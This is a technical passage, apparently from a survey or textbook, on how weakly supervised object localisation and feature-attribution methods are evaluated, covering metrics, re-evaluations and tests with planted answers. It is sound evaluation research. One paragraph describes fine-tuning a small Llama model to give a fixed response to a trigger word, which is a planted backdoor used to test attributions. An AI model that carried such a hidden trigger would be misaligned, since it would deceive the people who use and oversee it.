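Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes match. Suppose a duck's true box is 8 cells wide and 5 high, so it covers 40 cells. The predicted box covers 6 by 4 cells, or 24, and the two boxes share 5 by 4 cells, or 20:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{20}{40 + 24 - 20} = \frac{20}{44} \approx 0.45$$

By the usual standard, a box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one fails.

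The older papers mostly reported top-1 localisation accuracy, which counts an image only if the box is correct and the network also names the right class. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, wanted to measure localisation alone, so they always took the map for the true class. Their box accuracy is the share of the $N$ test images whose predicted box reaches an IoU of $\delta$ with the true box $B$:

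$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ \text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(s^{(n)}, \tau),\, B^{(n)}\big) \ge \delta \right]$$

Here $s^{(n)}$ is the score map of image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. MaxBoxAcc is the box accuracy at $\delta = 0.5$, using the threshold $\tau$ that gives the highest accuracy over the whole test set. After the paper was accepted, Choe and colleagues replaced it with MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the best box accuracies at $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. MaxBoxAccV2 also scores a box around every connected group of pixels, not just the largest, and uses the best match. The duck's box from the example would count as correct at 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 0.7.

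If a dataset has exact outlines, there is no need for boxes. Pixel precision is the share of the highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and pixel recall is the share of the object's pixels that are highlighted. Pixel average precision (PxAP) lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision, weighted by the gain in recall:

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

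Suppose an object has three pixels, and a map ranks two of them first, then a background pixel, then the third object pixel. Precision is 1 at each of the first two object pixels and ¾ at the third, so PxAP is ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ × ¾ ≈ 0.92.

### A duck's feet and the water

Choe and colleagues also proved that image labels alone may not be enough to find an object. They treat an image as a collection of small patches, each showing one recognisable thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. They assume an ideal learner that outputs the exact probability that an image is labelled "duck", given one of its patches. CAM estimates roughly this probability, because it scores every patch and trains the average score to match the image label.

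The following numbers are invented. Half of the images show ducks, and the middle columns give each kind of patch as a share of all patches.

| Patch | Share in duck images | Share in other images | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Feet | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |
| Water | 60% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Sky | 10% | 30% | 0.25 |

A correct map keeps the head and feet and drops the water and sky. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the water but loses the feet, and lowering it enough to keep the feet would still keep the water.

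The lemma generalises this. A threshold that sorts every patch correctly exists if and only if each object patch has at least as high a probability as each background patch. If this holds, a threshold between the two groups separates them. If some background patch scores higher than an object patch, no threshold can keep the object patch and drop the background patch. (The lemma assumes continuously distributed scores, so ties don't matter.)

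Choe and colleagues explain the example by noting that duck photographs contain far more water than feet. Their own formula shows that this is not enough:

$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{water} \mid \text{duck})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

Localisation fails if this ratio is below 1. If such feet appeared only in duck images, the probability for feet would be 1, and the probability for water could not exceed it, however much water the images showed. Localisation can fail when other animals in the data have similar feet and few images without ducks show water. Adding photographs of lakes without ducks would therefore help. If water made up 40% of the patches in the images without ducks, its probability would fall to 0.60, and a threshold of 0.65 would sort all four kinds correctly.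 Adding duck photographs with more visible feet would also help.

Choe and colleagues conclude that no WSOL method can succeed when the ratio is below 1. That goes further than the lemma, which covers only methods that score each patch by this probability. A method could also use the fact that objects tend to be compact, or features that a network learned from other data. But this extra information doesn't come from the labels, and without it a method has no way to learn that the water isn't part of the duck.

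Researchers had been getting some of the missing information from bounding boxes. One group chose its threshold after "observing a few qualitative results", and others compared settings on the test set. Since some use of boxes seemed inevitable, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same amount of box data.

### The re-evaluation

They compared CAM with five later methods:

- Hide-and-seek (HaS) hides random squares of the training images.
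- ACoL adds a second classifier that has to manage without the regions the first one finds most useful.
- SPG makes rough masks of object and background from its own activations and trains on them.
- ADL sometimes blanks out the strongest region of an internal layer during training.
- CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

Each method ran on three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50) and three datasets. ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird images, were already standard. Choe and colleagues assembled the third dataset from OpenImages, which includes object outlines, to have a benchmark that nobody had yet tuned a method to.

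The 2020 re-evaluation trained each of the 54 combinations with 30 random settings and chose the best setting using held-out images with boxes or outlines. This held-out set had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. The re-evaluation drew the settings from the whole feasible range, including values nobody would normally try, to keep human judgement out of the search. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

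The table shows MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and CUB, and PxAP for OpenImages, averaged over the three networks. The rows for the five later methods give the difference from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
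| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Few-shot model | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Central blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

In the re-evaluation, each of the five later methods has an average score within about one point of CAM's. Published top-1 localisation accuracy had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% on CUB, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

The gap between methods varies widely by network, which the averages don't show. On CUB, HaS beats CAM by 5.2 points with VGG and by 4.9 with ResNet-50, but loses by 4.4 with InceptionV3. A paper that tested only VGG on CUB could honestly have reported a substantial gain. The earlier papers used combinations of network and dataset that hardly overlapped, so readers could not easily notice such reversals.

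The few-shot model trains on the held-out images that the other methods use only to choose hyperparameters. It is a simple network that predicts whether each pixel belongs to the object, and it beats the average of every WSOL method on all three datasets. Its 92.0% on CUB is less surprising given that all the classes are birds, so the 1,000 labelled images all show the same kind of object. With ResNet-50, one or two labelled images per class were enough to beat CAM on CUB and OpenImages, while ImageNet took eight to ten.

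The central blob is the same map for every photograph, brightest in the middle and fading outwards. It scores 52.3 because photographers tend to put the subject in the centre. A localisation score of 60 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. On CUB, 66% of the randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob.

Choe and colleagues had originally used the network from the point in each training run where localisation was best on the held-out images, but they later came to see these peaks as mostly noise. With the final networks and MaxBoxAccV2, CAM averaged 61.2, and the other five methods were 0.3 to 2.0 points behind. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), also switched from boxes to outlines on CUB and set aside a fifth of the labelled images to choose the few-shot model's settings. CAM averaged 64.5, the other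 five were 0.5 to 3.7 points behind, and the few-shot model reached 72.3. CAM remained competitive in all three rounds, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the scoring.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the episode a scandal and says that CAM, the simplest method, performs best on average when everything is done correctly.

### Where the earlier gains came from

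With a fixed threshold, a method can score higher just by making its maps flatter. In the table's example, a duck fills four strips of equal size, from head to tail, with water beside it. The second map is the square root of the first.

| Map | Head | Breast | Back | Tail | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Square root | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

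With the usual threshold of 0.2, the original map selects only the head (IoU 0.25), while its square root selects the whole duck (IoU 1). The strips have the same ranking in both maps, and with a threshold of 0.05 the original also selects the whole duck. Taking the square root of every map in a test set could therefore raise the older scores considerably without adding any information about where the object is. MaxBoxAcc gives the two maps the same score because it uses the best threshold for each method.

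Something similar happened with the real methods. On one of Choe and colleagues' duck photographs, CAM's map peaks sharply on the face, while those of HaS and ACoL extend over the body, but the boxes are about equally good when each map is given its best threshold. The papers also didn't all use the same threshold. CutMix used 0.15 instead of 0.2, SPG searched for a good value, and the ADL paper didn't discuss its choice.

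Tuning on the test set is the other main source of apparent progress, and it helps complicated methods most. CAM has few settings to adjust, while ACoL and ADL have additional ones that control how much of the image to erase. On CUB, the scores of ACoL and ADL varied widely over the 30 trials, with standard deviations of 11.9 and 9.8 points. A researcher who picks the best of many results on the test set will report a high score even if the method is no better than CAM on average. In the re-evaluation, localisation improved as these methods erased less.

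Top-1 localisation accuracy can also rise because a network classifies objects better. In the journal version, HaS classified 2.8 points more accurately than CAM, and ACoL 2.3 points, although both localised worse. The length of training and the number of images per training step also changed MaxBoxAcc by about 10 points, and the original papers didn't state these settings. Nobody has worked out how much of the published gains each cause explains.

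### Gradient maps as localisers

The journal version also tested some of the attribution methods from the removal tests as localisers. Choe and colleagues first blurred the gradient-based maps heavily, because this improved the maps' scores. The table gives PxAP on OpenImages, averaged over the three networks and the 100 classes.

| Method | PxAP |
|---|---|
| CAM | 60.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.5 |
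| Gradient | 54.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 54.2 |
| Central blob | 46.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 44.4 |

SmoothGrad, here applied to the plain gradient, does worse than a blob that does not depend on the photograph. Yet in ROAD with retraining, SmoothGrad ranked first among four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. Integrated Gradients comes close to CAM here, although it did worse than random removal on photographs in ROAR. The networks and datasets differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but a method's rank in one kind of test is a poor guide to its rank in another.

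### Choosing models without box labels

The 2020 protocol gives every method the same number of boxes, but someone with only image labels has none. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object in particular to its use of boxes from held-out images to select models and boxes from the test images to find the best threshold. They also report, based on public code, that some recent methods still use the test set for validation.

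Classification accuracy is a poor substitute for the missing boxes when selecting models. On CUB, localisation typically peaks early in training and then declines while classification keeps improving, so the best classifier is rarely the best localiser. When Murtaza and colleagues selected CAM models by classification accuracy and set the threshold with a standard automatic method, MaxBoxAcc on CUB fell from 70.40% to 29.37%. Most of the loss seems to come from the threshold, since selecting by classification accuracy still gave 66.98% when the threshold was chosen on the test boxes.

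They propose making approximate boxes by machine:

1. Let an existing model propose boxes for the held-out images. They tried Selective Search, which merges similar regions without any training, a region proposal network (RPN), which learned from hand-drawn boxes in other datasets, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions.
2. For Selective Search and the RPN, keep the boxes that contain the peak of a CAM map for the image's label, and choose the highest-scoring one. For CLIP, take the largest box around the region that it highlights for the label.
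3. Use these pseudo-boxes to choose the settings, the moment to stop training and a single threshold.
4. Apply this threshold unchanged to the test images.

On CUB, the pseudo-boxes' average IoU with the true boxes is 71% for the RPN, 69% for CLIP and 40% for Selective Search. These errors matter less here than in training, because the boxes are only used to pick the better of two models. In a separate experiment, Murtaza and colleagues distorted the true boxes and found that even very noisy ones led to good choices of model.

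With pseudo-boxes from the RPN and CLIP, CAM reached 68.93% and 67.98% respectively on CUB, not far below the 70.40% it reached with true boxes and a test-set threshold. With Selective Search it reached only 22.79%, though a test-set threshold would have raised this to 61.20%. The boxes were therefore of some use for choosing a model but too inaccurate for setting the threshold.

The protocol is more realistic than its predecessor, but it still relies indirectly on box labels. People drew boxes for the RPN's training data, and some of that information reaches the WSOL method through the pseudo-boxes. CLIP avoids this problem and did nearly as well on CUB and better on ImageNet, so it seems the better choice.

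### A score of 98% and an average overlap of 73%

Murtaza and colleagues also compared MaxBoxAcc with the plain average of the IoU. These are their results for CAM and three later transformer-based methods, selected with true boxes.

| Method | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | CUB, average IoU | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | ImageNet, average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (2016) | 70.40 | 56.71 | 64.06 | 57.89 |
| TS-CAM (2021) | 90.19 | 69.78 | 66.75 | 59.54 |
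| SCM (2022) | 91.56 | 70.27 | 61.76 | 54.55 |
| SAT (2023) | 92.14 | 73.67 | 70.12 | 62.80 |

SAT's developers reported a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on CUB, which makes the dataset look solved. Murtaza and colleagues contrast this with an average IoU of 73.12% (73.67% in their tables). The two figures come from different runs, but SAT's MaxBoxAcc in Murtaza and colleagues' own run was 92.14%, still far above the average IoU.

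The gap arises because MaxBoxAcc counts an IoU of 0.501 as a success and one of 0.499 as a failure. A box with the right centre and shape that is 15% too narrow and 15% too short has an IoU of about 0.72. If every box were like that, MaxBoxAcc would be 100%, even though the boxes would be accurate enough to find the bird but not to measure it. Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting the average IoU alongside MaxBoxAcc.

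The table also shows uneven progress since 2020. The gains on birds are large by either measure and hold under a common protocol, so they are much more reliable than the earlier gains. The newer networks probably explain part of the improvement, since CAM ran on a ResNet-50 here. On ImageNet, the best method is only about 6 points ahead of CAM, and SCM scores below CAM despite its strong results on birds.

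### Results from 2025 and 2026

The latest methods also do considerably better on ImageNet. *TeD-Loc* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to match image patches to CLIP's representation of the class name. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) uses DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images, without changing it, and trains fewer than 800,000 additional weights to separate object, background and ambiguous regions. The table compares both with the 2020 figures.

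| Method | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, 2020 re-evaluation | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Few-shot model, 2020 | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| TeD-Loc | 75.6 | 98.7 | – |
| TriLite | 77.9 | 98.5 | 73.3 |

A variant of TeD-Loc that locates objects directly through the class name reaches 77.18% on ImageNet, so TriLite's lead there is small. TeD-Loc still has higher top-1 localisation, at 70.0% against TriLite's 65.5%, because it classifies objects more accurately.

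Both methods beat the few-shot model of 2020, which no method in the re-evaluation did on average. But that model used older networks, and a fair comparison would require training it on DINOv2 or CLIP features too. Some of the apparent progress also still comes from a weak baseline. Sabaghi and Oramas list CAM with VGG at 55.1% on CUB, although Choe and colleagues had obtained 71.1% with the same kind of network by tuning it properly.

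Much of the real improvement seems to come from pretraining. Sabaghi and Oramas trained the same small module on three pretrained networks. It reached 71.7% on ImageNet with a network pretrained on ImageNet labels, 73.2% with one pretrained on the same images without labels, and 77.9% with DINOv2, which also divides the image into slightly finer patches. They also tested TokenCut, which separates object from background using only the similarity between patches. It scored 91.1% on CUB and 66.8% on ImageNet without using class labels to find the object.

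This fits the duck lemma. If labels can't show where the duck ends and the water begins, that information has to come from somewhere else, and a network trained on millions of images has learned which patches belong together. It also stretches the meaning of weak supervision. *Pro2SAM* (2025) gets its outlines from the Segment Anything model, which was trained on images with object masks.

TriLite still sometimes mistakes background for the object. In some ImageNet photographs labelled "basketball" or "skis", its map covers large parts of the surroundings instead of the object. TriLite can also lose points for being too precise. When a branch hides part of a bird, the map correctly leaves out the branch and splits into pieces, and a box around one piece is too small. Drawing a single box around all the pieces raised MaxBoxAcc on CUB by 0.7 points.

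Papers still differ in how they report results. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses Choe and colleagues' code and MaxBoxAccV2, and *Pro2SAM* reports box accuracy at IoUs of up to 0.9. *Region-CAM* (2025) still relies on top-1 and top-5 localisation accuracy, which combine classification and localisation in one score. Few recent methods report results on OpenImages, the dataset that Choe and colleagues added because nobody had tuned a method to it.

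## Localisation as evidence of faithfulness, and tests with a planted answer

Papers on feature attribution often report how well a map locates the object in an image and treat a good score as evidence that the map is faithful to the network. That inference depends on which parts of the image the network uses, and nobody knows this for an ordinary classifier. Several teams have therefore built images, or whole networks, for which they know the answer.

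### Three scores for one map

The pointing game scores a map only by the location of its highest pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, count a hit if that pixel falls on an object of the class in question or within 15 pixels of it, and a miss otherwise. They wanted to compare how well maps pick out one object in a crowded scene. Later papers adopted the score as a test of explanations.

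A second score thresholds the map and computes its overlap (IoU) with a box or outline. A third, which *Respect the model* (2024) calls attribution localisation, is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the object:

$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(a_i, 0)}$$

These scores can disagree about the same map. For example, imagine a photograph divided into ten equal strips, four showing a duck and six showing water. Map P assigns 10 to the strip with the duck's head and 1 to every other strip. Map Q assigns 3 to each duck strip, 4 to one water strip and 0 to the rest. The overlap score uses a threshold of 20% of each map's peak.

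| Map | Pointing game | Share inside | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | hit | 68% | 0.25 |
| Q | miss | 75% | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues found that two localisation tests ranked two versions of their method in opposite orders. One version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves the most distinctive part of the animal. With the network GoogLeNet, this version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on a standard set of photographs, against 79.3% without subtraction. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, its error rate was higher, at 57.0% against 38.7%.

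### From "it finds the object" to "it is faithful"

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. People have drawn a box around the object that the label names.
2. The network's evidence for the label lies inside the box.
3. A faithful map highlights the network's evidence.
4. So a faithful map highlights the inside of the box.
5. This map highlights the inside of the box, so it is faithful.

Step 2 is a claim about the network, and drawing boxes does not test it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) points out that the pointing game, IoU and weakly supervised localisation all assume that a map should overlap with the box. If a classifier uses the water to recognise ducks, a faithful map covers the water and scores zero on all three metrics.

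Step 5 reverses step 4. Even if faithful maps highlight the box, unfaithful ones may too. A segmentation program with no access to the classifier could outline the duck and score almost perfectly. In Zhang and colleagues' first set of photographs, a dot in the middle of every picture hit the object 69.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for LRP explaining one of the networks. In COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the dot hit only 27.7% of the time. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) concludes that any method that favours the foreground will gain on such scores, whatever the model does.

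A high score is also weak evidence that the map gets the details right, even when step 2 is true. If the network uses the duck's head and the map marks its tail, the share inside is still 100%.

Zhang and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to interpret a miss. For the word "father", their map concentrates on the child in the picture, and they take this as a discovery that the classifier seems to associate fathers with children. For a picture with a sink, the map highlights the faucet, and they list this as a failure, although they explain it in much the same way, by noting that sinks and faucets usually appear together. The pointing game would record a miss in both cases. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests combining the pointing game with a test that alters the image. If a map misses the object but marks pixels the classifier needs, it may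 reveal that the classifier has learned something effective and unexpected.

An experiment by Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, shows how much the score depends on the network. They pasted shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the pasted object. In the balanced set, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the other set, certain objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, so the background was a useful clue. These are the shares of attribution that fell on the object:

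| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Gradient times input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |

The methods are the same in every column. (DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network.) Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that all three methods are poor, but their attributions probably showed correctly that the network had learned to use the background. That network was also the more accurate of the two convolutional ones, at 92.5% against 86.2%, so its reliance on the background could not have been detected from its accuracy.

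### When localisation is informative

The balanced images also provide the best argument for localisation scores. If the background carries no information about the class, a well-trained network should make little use of it, so attribution that falls there needs an explanation. The transformer's 70% could mean that the maps are worse for transformers or that the background really does influence this transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect the second, because a transformer can attend to any patch from the first layer, while a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods and combines them.

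Localisation tests leave the image unaltered, so they avoid the unfamiliar inputs that make removal tests less reliable. Because the two kinds of test have different weaknesses, agreement between them is some evidence of faithfulness. Kim and colleagues make this argument for their variant of Integrated Gradients, citing localisation as part of a "triangulated empirical case" for its faithfulness. Their variant wins the pointing game on all three networks. They also write that it has the best box overlap on two of the three, but in their table it comes first on one, second on another and third on the last.

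Box overlap hardly separates most of the methods. On ResNet-18, gradient times input has an overlap of 0.490 and Kim and colleagues' method 0.508, but their insertion-minus-deletion scores are far apart, at 0.104 and 0.342. SAMP ranks third of ten by insertion minus deletion there but has the lowest box overlap on all three networks. The two tests seem to measure different properties rather than provide independent checks on the same one.

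### Image grids

Arranging photographs in a grid gives a better reason to believe that the evidence lies in a known place. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, placed four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then computed the attribution map for one class and measured the share of positive attribution that fell in its cell. An attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, or 0.11 on a 3 × 3 grid. The test needs no bounding boxes, and it doesn't penalise attribution to the water around a duck, because the water is in the duck's cell.

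But the network still processes the whole grid. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one can raise the score for the other, and a faithful map should then mark both. Rao and colleagues prevented this with a modified network called DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier, so pixels in one cell cannot affect the output for another. This avoids the hole or fill value that deleting the other cells would leave, which could influence the network. To catch methods that merely highlight anything typical of the class, they put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Such a method will mark both, even though only one can affect the output.

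They ran 2,000 attributions per method in each setting:

- GradCAM does well on the ordinary grid but worse on DiFull. It averages the gradient over the whole grid, so it cannot tell the photograph that counts from its twin, and marks both.
- The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation do poorly on the ordinary grid, where positive attribution is almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside. On DiFull they are nearly perfect.
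- Occlusion does well on DiFull, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. RISE does poorly everywhere, because its random masks cover pixels in several cells at once and share the credit among them.
- LRP does well throughout, but its score depends heavily on how much extra weight it gives to positive contributions, and the score counts only positive attribution.

Near-perfect scores on DiFull are weak evidence that a gradient-based method is faithful. Once the connections to the other cells are cut, the gradient there is zero, so the method cannot fail. Guided backpropagation also passes, even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. DiFull can prove that a method marks pixels that had no influence, but it cannot test whether the method ranks the pixels inside the connected cell correctly.

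Rao and colleagues also found that much of GradCAM's lead on the ordinary grid comes from having an easier task. GradCAM usually explains only the last part of the network, starting from a late layer that has already detected whole objects. Integrated Gradients did about as well when applied at the same layer. Its pixel-level maps for the network VGG19 also beat GradCAM after they were smoothed with a filter 257 pixels wide, which is wider than a cell. Blurry maps therefore have an advantage, as they do in ROAR. Here the blur has a plausible justification, since it lets positive and negative noise cancel, but a test with four large cells can't measure how much fine detail is lost.

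Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the grid test to negative attributions. Two of the four cells in their grid show the target class. Suppose a map puts +60 and −20 in total on these two cells, and +30 and −10 on the other two. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls in the target cells, 60/90 or 67%. Specificity is the share of attribution in the other cells that is negative, 10/40 or 25%. Most of the map's positive attribution is therefore on the target class, but little of the attribution in the other cells marks evidence against that class.

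No method did well on every measure. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet grids, the best average specificity was below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Precision was much lower for grids of two similar mountain dogs than for grids of cats and sports cars. Fresz and colleagues had expected this because the network has trouble telling the dogs apart, and they warn that a low score can come from either a bad map or a bad model. They also note that a map that marks a single pixel in the right cell gets a perfect score but explains almost nothing.

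### AttributionLab: a network with weights set by hand

Grids and balanced backgrounds control the images, but a trained network may still ignore part of what the tester planted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *AttributionLab* with a training set of two pictures. One has rectangles in the centre and at the edge, and the other has round shapes in both places. The trained network classified both pictures correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge shapes, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when shown only the central shapes. A tester who had counted both shapes as the correct answer would have marked down a faithful map for leaving out the centre.

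Their solution was to choose the weights themselves. Each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark background with the RGB value (20, 20, 20), and the network must name the colour with the most pixels. To detect a colour, it first needs a unit that recognises a particular whole number. The building block is

$$I_{>n}(x) = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x - n) - \max(0, x - n - 1)\big)$$

which is 1 if $x$ is greater than $n$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ therefore gives 1 only for $x = 5$. Three such detectors check the red, green and blue values, and a further unit adds their outputs and subtracts 2, so it is active only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Extra units respond to any colour outside the plan and disturb the counts unpredictably, to imitate a trained network's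 behaviour on unfamiliar input.

The planted answer is +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours and 0 for the background. The score, F1, combines the attribution's precision and recall on the planted pixels, and a method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | If the sign does not count | On positive or negative pixels separately |
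| LIME | With segments from the Segment Anything model | With segments from Felzenszwalb's older algorithm |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | With the true background colour as reference or fill | With black |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | On positive pixels, against a smoothed answer | Not designed to find negative pixels |

(IBA adds noise inside the network to find out which information it needs, and ExPerturb searches for the mask that best preserves the output.)

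The failure with a black reference is striking because (0, 0, 0) and (20, 20, 20) look almost the same to a person, but it is debatable whether the attribution is wrong. With that reference, Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the network's output for this image and its output for a black one. The network was not designed to handle black pixels, so changing a background pixel from black to dark grey changes its output, and some credit for the background is correct. On a second hand-built network, which counts white pixels on a black background, the method was nearly perfect.

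The rent formula had the same ambiguity, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) also finds it in a neural network trained on simulated tabular data. Planting the mechanism therefore doesn't determine the correct attribution unless the tester also chooses a reference.

The planted answer is reliable about which pixels of the winning colour matter, but much less reliable about the size of negative contributions. In an image with 10 red, 9 blue and 2 green pixels, removing one blue pixel raises the probability of red by 0.15, while removing one green pixel raises it by about 0.0001. The planted answer gives both pixels −1. Neither pixel affects the score for red before the softmax.

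The AttributionLab team also used the planted answer to check the deletion and insertion tests, filling removed pixels with black. Integrated Gradients ranked first of eight methods in both tests, but seventh when scored against the winning colour's pixels. A method gains when its reference matches the fill, so this result would be expected if Integrated Gradients also used a black reference. The team reports rank correlations with the planted answer of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, rising to 0.42 and 0.61 in a network without the disturbance from unplanned colours.

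These figures don't match the rankings in the paper's appendix, which give −0.36 and −0.19 with the disturbance and 0.76 and 0.67 without it. Both versions support the conclusion that unfamiliar inputs distort removal tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the first ranking uses only the positive pixels as its answer and the second uses all of them.

### XAI-Units: one behaviour at a time

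Lee and colleagues test attribution methods with the equivalent of software unit tests, which each check one small function. Most of their tests use small hand-built networks for tabular data that each display one behaviour. The table gives the mean squared error against the expected attribution, so 0 is best. In the "cancelling" network one feature can switch off another, and in the "interacting" network one feature sets another's weight. In the "meaningful zero" network a value of 0 affects the output, as a heart rate of 0 would.

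| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling | Interacting | Meaningful zero | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME (linear) | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 |

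Every method handles a weighted sum. Gradient times input fails on the meaningful zero because it multiplies the gradient by that zero. The invented function $f = \max(0, x - 10c)$, evaluated at $x = 0.8$ and $c = 1$, shows what goes wrong with cancellation. The output is 0 all along the straight line from (0, 0) to this point, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to both features. The Shapley value also includes the case where $x$ is added first, which raises the output to 0.8 before $c$ cancels it, so it assigns +0.4 to $x$ and −0.4 to $c$.

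The clearest success of tests with a planted answer was finding a software bug. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this test, while the other methods had none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used library, which applied DeepLIFT's normalisation step to the probabilities instead of to the scores before the softmax. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary network, where the right attributions are unknown, the result would have been another unexplained disagreement between methods.

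For text, they fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. Removing one word at a time put 100% of the attribution on the trigger, Shapley sampling 67% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, the methods ranked in the same order, but word removal put only 8% of the attribution on the trigger, evidently because the response no longer depended on the trigger alone.

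### Does the result carry over to trained networks?

AttributionLab argues that its results matter for other models because developers usually present an attribution method as working for a whole class of models. One counterexample refutes that claim, though passing the test proves nothing about other models. This argument is valid but limited. Someone with a trained ResNet-50 wants to know whether a method works on similar networks, and a trained network is unlikely to contain units that respond to exactly one colour out of 16.7 million.

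Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they repeated their tabular tests with trained networks. On the cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while that of Shapley sampling rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so the order reversed. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, which leaves some gradient for the method to follow. The weakness is real, but the hand-built network exaggerated it. (The trained network also predicted imperfectly, so the expected attributions may not fit it exactly.)

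The sensitivity to the reference seems to carry over better to trained networks. On an ordinary ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues changed the reference of Integrated Gradients from black to a blurred copy of the photograph, and insertion minus deletion rose from 0.156 to 0.304. Part of that gain may come from the blurred reference matching the test's own fill more closely. Still, AttributionLab traced the sensitivity to a network that reacts to a supposedly neutral fill, and this can also happen in a trained network. The ResNet-50 that Picard and colleagues tested confidently predicted some class for most of their pure-fill images.

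## The Shapley value on a ranking test: the efficiency axiom

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing up a prediction among features that meets four simple conditions, or axioms. Most attribution methods have no such guarantee. Kwon and Zou (2022) showed in *WeightedSHAP* that the Shapley value can still rank features badly, putting the less informative one first even in a linear model with two features. They traced the problem to the efficiency axiom, which requires the attributions to add up to the prediction.

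### From a value function to the Shapley value

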